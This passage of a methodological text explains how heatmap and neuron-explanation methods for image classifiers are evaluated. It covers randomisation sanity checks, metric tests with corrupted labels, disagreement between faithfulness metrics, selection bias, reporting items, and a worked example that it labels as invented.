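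Heatmaps should also change when the weights do. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed clearly, but those from Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, barely changed, whether it was used alone or combined with Grad-CAM. They also trained networks to memorise shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images. Guided Backprop still marked plausible parts of handwritten digits, although these networks had learned nothing general about digits.

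The result of a randomisation test can depend on how the software displays a heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues found that when they kept the signs of Integrated Gradients values, randomising the top layers was enough to remove the agreement between the original and new heatmaps. When they took absolute values, the heatmaps remained similar, and the outline of the bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers.

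Failing this test is a good reason to reject a method for explaining what a network has learned, but passing it is much weaker evidence in the method's favor, because a program that output meaningless noise computed from the weights would also pass.

### Testing metrics with wrong labels

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics for descriptions of single units, such as "this filter responds to dogs". Their example is a unit that is active on pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active only on the dogs and the cat.

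| Description | Active images that fit the description | Fitting images that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the IoU identifies "pet" as the right description. The first score, which Oikarinen and colleagues call recall, does not distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second, precision, does not distinguish it from "dog" or "cat".

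To test this in general, they damaged the correct labels for each unit in two ways. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the positive labels to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds an equal number of false ones to imitate a description that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows the percentage of units whose score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over eight settings with image and language models.

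| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 | yes |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 95.6 | 99.5 | yes |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | yes |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | yes |
| ROC area | 95.0 | 59.2 | no |
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 | no |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | no |

To pass, a metric had to score above 90% on both tests, and also on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. Only the five metrics in the table passed. Most failures came from rare concepts. On simulated units active on more than 10% of the inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra-labels test. Small parts are rare in this sense because they cover few pixels, which is another reason to avoid the ROC area for them.

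A good metric can fail if the test images are poorly chosen. Correlation failed when half of the 50 test inputs came from the 0.2% that activated the unit most, because the sample contained too few ordinary inputs. Correlation's result in the extra-labels test dropped from 99.9% to 60.3%. Purity, the score for prototypes that uses only the ten strongest matches, is essentially recall. A prototype that responds only to red beaks can have a purity of 1 for "beak" even though it does not respond to most beaks.

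Oikarinen and colleagues also used units with a known meaning, such as those in a classifier's output layer, to test how consistently each metric ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. F1 and IoU both scored 0.81, and recall scored 0.67. Cosine similarity is very sensitive to a unit's average activation, and IoU probably loses some information when the activations are thresholded. All these metrics measure how well a description fits a unit's activations, so even the best of them cannot show that the network uses the unit.

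### Metrics that disagree

Faithfulness metrics, which change pixels and measure the effect on the network's output, also have problems. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used three of them to compare four heatmap methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The first metric starts with the pixels that have the highest heatmap values, and the class score should fall quickly if the heatmap is good. The second starts with the lowest values, and the score should fall slowly. The third changes single pixels and correlates the effects with the heatmap's values.

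The first two metrics ranked the methods in roughly opposite orders. The edge detector was among the best when the lowest-valued pixels were replaced first, because it gives low values to large areas of even colour, and changing those removes little information. The rankings also depended on the replacement colour. On the highest-first metric, gradient times input came first with the dataset's average colour, but SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, came first with random colours.

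Tomsett and colleagues then ranked the methods separately for each photograph and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 if all the rankings are the same and about 0 if they are random. Researchers often want at least 0.65. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. The average scores still had very narrow confidence intervals because the study used 10,000 photographs. A method can therefore be reliably better on average and still be an unreliable choice for a single photograph. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and concluded that these metrics can be unreliable, which is a reason to repeat the check on one's own data.

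In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) compared eight heatmap methods on ImageNet photographs with insertion and deletion tests. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image in the order given by the heatmap, and the class score should rise quickly if the heatmap is good. Deletion removes pixels from the original image in the same order, and the score should drop quickly. For a ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients ranked first on deletion but seventh on insertion, while RISE ranked first on insertion but sixth on deletion.

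For each heatmap method, Vandersmissen and Oramas also correlated the two metrics across photographs, after reversing deletion so that higher was better for both. The correlations were between −0.64 and −0.72, so a heatmap that did well on one metric tended to do badly on the other. Part of this may be due to the photographs rather than the heatmaps. If the network is very confident about a photograph, the class score tends to be high throughout both procedures, which improves the insertion result and worsens the deletion result.

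One study found that some metrics depend heavily on whether a heatmap is sparse or smooth. The average drop multiplies each pixel by its heatmap value and measures how much of the class score is lost. A sparse heatmap leaves an almost black image, so it scores badly even if it marks the right pixels. Blurring the heatmaps reduced the average drop from 96.9% to 45.0% for Integrated Gradients and from 97.0% to 49.1% for SmoothGrad, but changed pointing game scores by at most half a point.

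The pointing game's correlations with the other metrics were all between −0.30 and 0.30. Vandersmissen and Oramas conclude that good localisation is not the same as good explanation and advise against using the pointing game to judge explanations. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because 80% to 93% of the peaks were hits, which limits how strong the correlations could be.

### Choosing the best part

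Many scores for filters and prototypes keep only the result for the best-matching part, which raises them by chance. Suppose there are five parts, and a filter matches each of them in 20% of images by chance. In a sample of 20 images, each part gets 4 matches on average, but some parts are luckier than others. If the parts' results are independent, the average for the luckiest part is

Σ (1 − F(k)⁵), summed over k = 0, 1, …, 19,

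where F(k) is the probability that a single part gets at most k matches. The sum is 6.1, so the best part's observed rate averages just over 0.30, although every true rate is 0.20. With the 15 parts of CUB, it would average about 0.36. With five parts and 200 images, it would still be about 0.23.

The remedy is to choose the part on one set of images and score it on another. In the example, the chosen part's rate on new images would average 0.20 again. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise recommend evaluating a description on different data from those that produced it. All photographs of the same bird should go into the same set. When there are too few images to split, a researcher can score a random-weight network the same way, including choosing the best part, to see how high a score chance alone can produce.

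Choosing a layer, a threshold or training settings has the same effect, and a method with more settings has more chances to score well by luck. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* gave every method 30 random combinations of settings. For CUB, it chose among them using 1,000 newly collected bird photographs. Under these conditions, the five newer methods tested on CUB averaged 1.0 to 5.5 points below CAM, although earlier papers had reported steady progress since CAM.

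### What a report must state

In their survey, Dembinsky and colleagues found no agreed protocol for evaluating explanations and warned that authors can pick favourable example pictures. Readers therefore need enough detail to judge each result on its own.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Claim | whether it concerns where an explanation lands or what the network uses |
| Images | dataset, number, exclusions, cropping, and overlap with the training data |
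| Annotations | version, merged or missing labels, and agreement between annotators |
| Network | design, accuracy, and the class that the explanation is for |
| Explanation | layer, treatment of negative values, blurring and enlargement |
| Metric | formula, threshold, tolerance, and the size of any region around a keypoint |
| Choices | every part, filter or setting chosen by its score, the number of options, and the images used to choose |
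| Baselines | the score of each one after the same processing |
| Results | counts and intervals for each part as well as the total |
| Robustness | results with a second metric and with retrained networks |
| Example pictures | how the authors picked them, preferably at random |

### An invented evaluation

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher names each prototype of a bird classifier "head", "torso" or "tail", after the part it matches most often in 200 photographs. To check whether the prototypes match the parts they are named after, the researcher tests them on 100 other photographs, each of a different bird and none from the training data. Each photograph is cropped to the bird, and the classifier identifies all 100 correctly.

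For each photograph, the researcher takes the prototype that adds most to the predicted species' score. The prototype scores a hit if the centre of its match lies inside the mask of the part it is named after. The researcher then tests whether each baseline hits the same part in the same photograph.

| Location | Hits in 100 photographs |
|---|---|
| Random point in the image | 27 |
| Random point on the bird | 44 |
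| Peak of an edge detector | 49 |
| Prototype match, random weights | 55 |
| Image centre | 60 |
| Prototype match, trained network | 80 |

The 95% confidence interval for a hit rate p in n photographs is approximately

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For p = 0.80 and n = 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from 71% to 87%. The formula assumes independent photographs, so five prototypes tested on each of 20 photographs would not count as 100 independent observations. It also does not account for how much retraining the network would change the result.

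The image centre is the strongest baseline, and its 60 hits are well below the interval. Because both methods are tested on the same photographs, the researcher can also compare them directly. The prototype alone hits in 26 photographs and the centre alone in 6, while both hit or both miss in the other 68. The prototypes' hit rate is therefore 20 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 30. Rescoring with a second annotator's masks lowers the prototypes' total only from 80 to 78.

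The results are less consistent across individual parts. The last column gives the probability that the two "only" columns would be split at least this unevenly if prototypes and centre were equally good.

| Part | Photographs | Prototype hits (95% interval) | Centre hits | Only prototype | Only centre | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 25 | 19 (57–89%) | 7 | 15 | 3 | 0.008 |
| Torso | 60 | 54 (80–95%) | 51 | 5 | 2 | 0.45 |
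| Tail | 15 | 7 (25–70%) | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.13 |

The torso has the highest hit rate but provides the least evidence, because the image centre does almost as well. The tail result is promising, but 15 photographs are too few to be sure. The data justify this sentence: "In 100 new, cropped photographs, the strongest prototype landed on its named part 80 times (95% interval 71 to 87), compared with 60 for the image centre; the advantage was clear for heads, uncertain for tails and not detectable for torsos." The researcher would have to remove the heads and measure the change in the score before adding that the classifier relies on heads.
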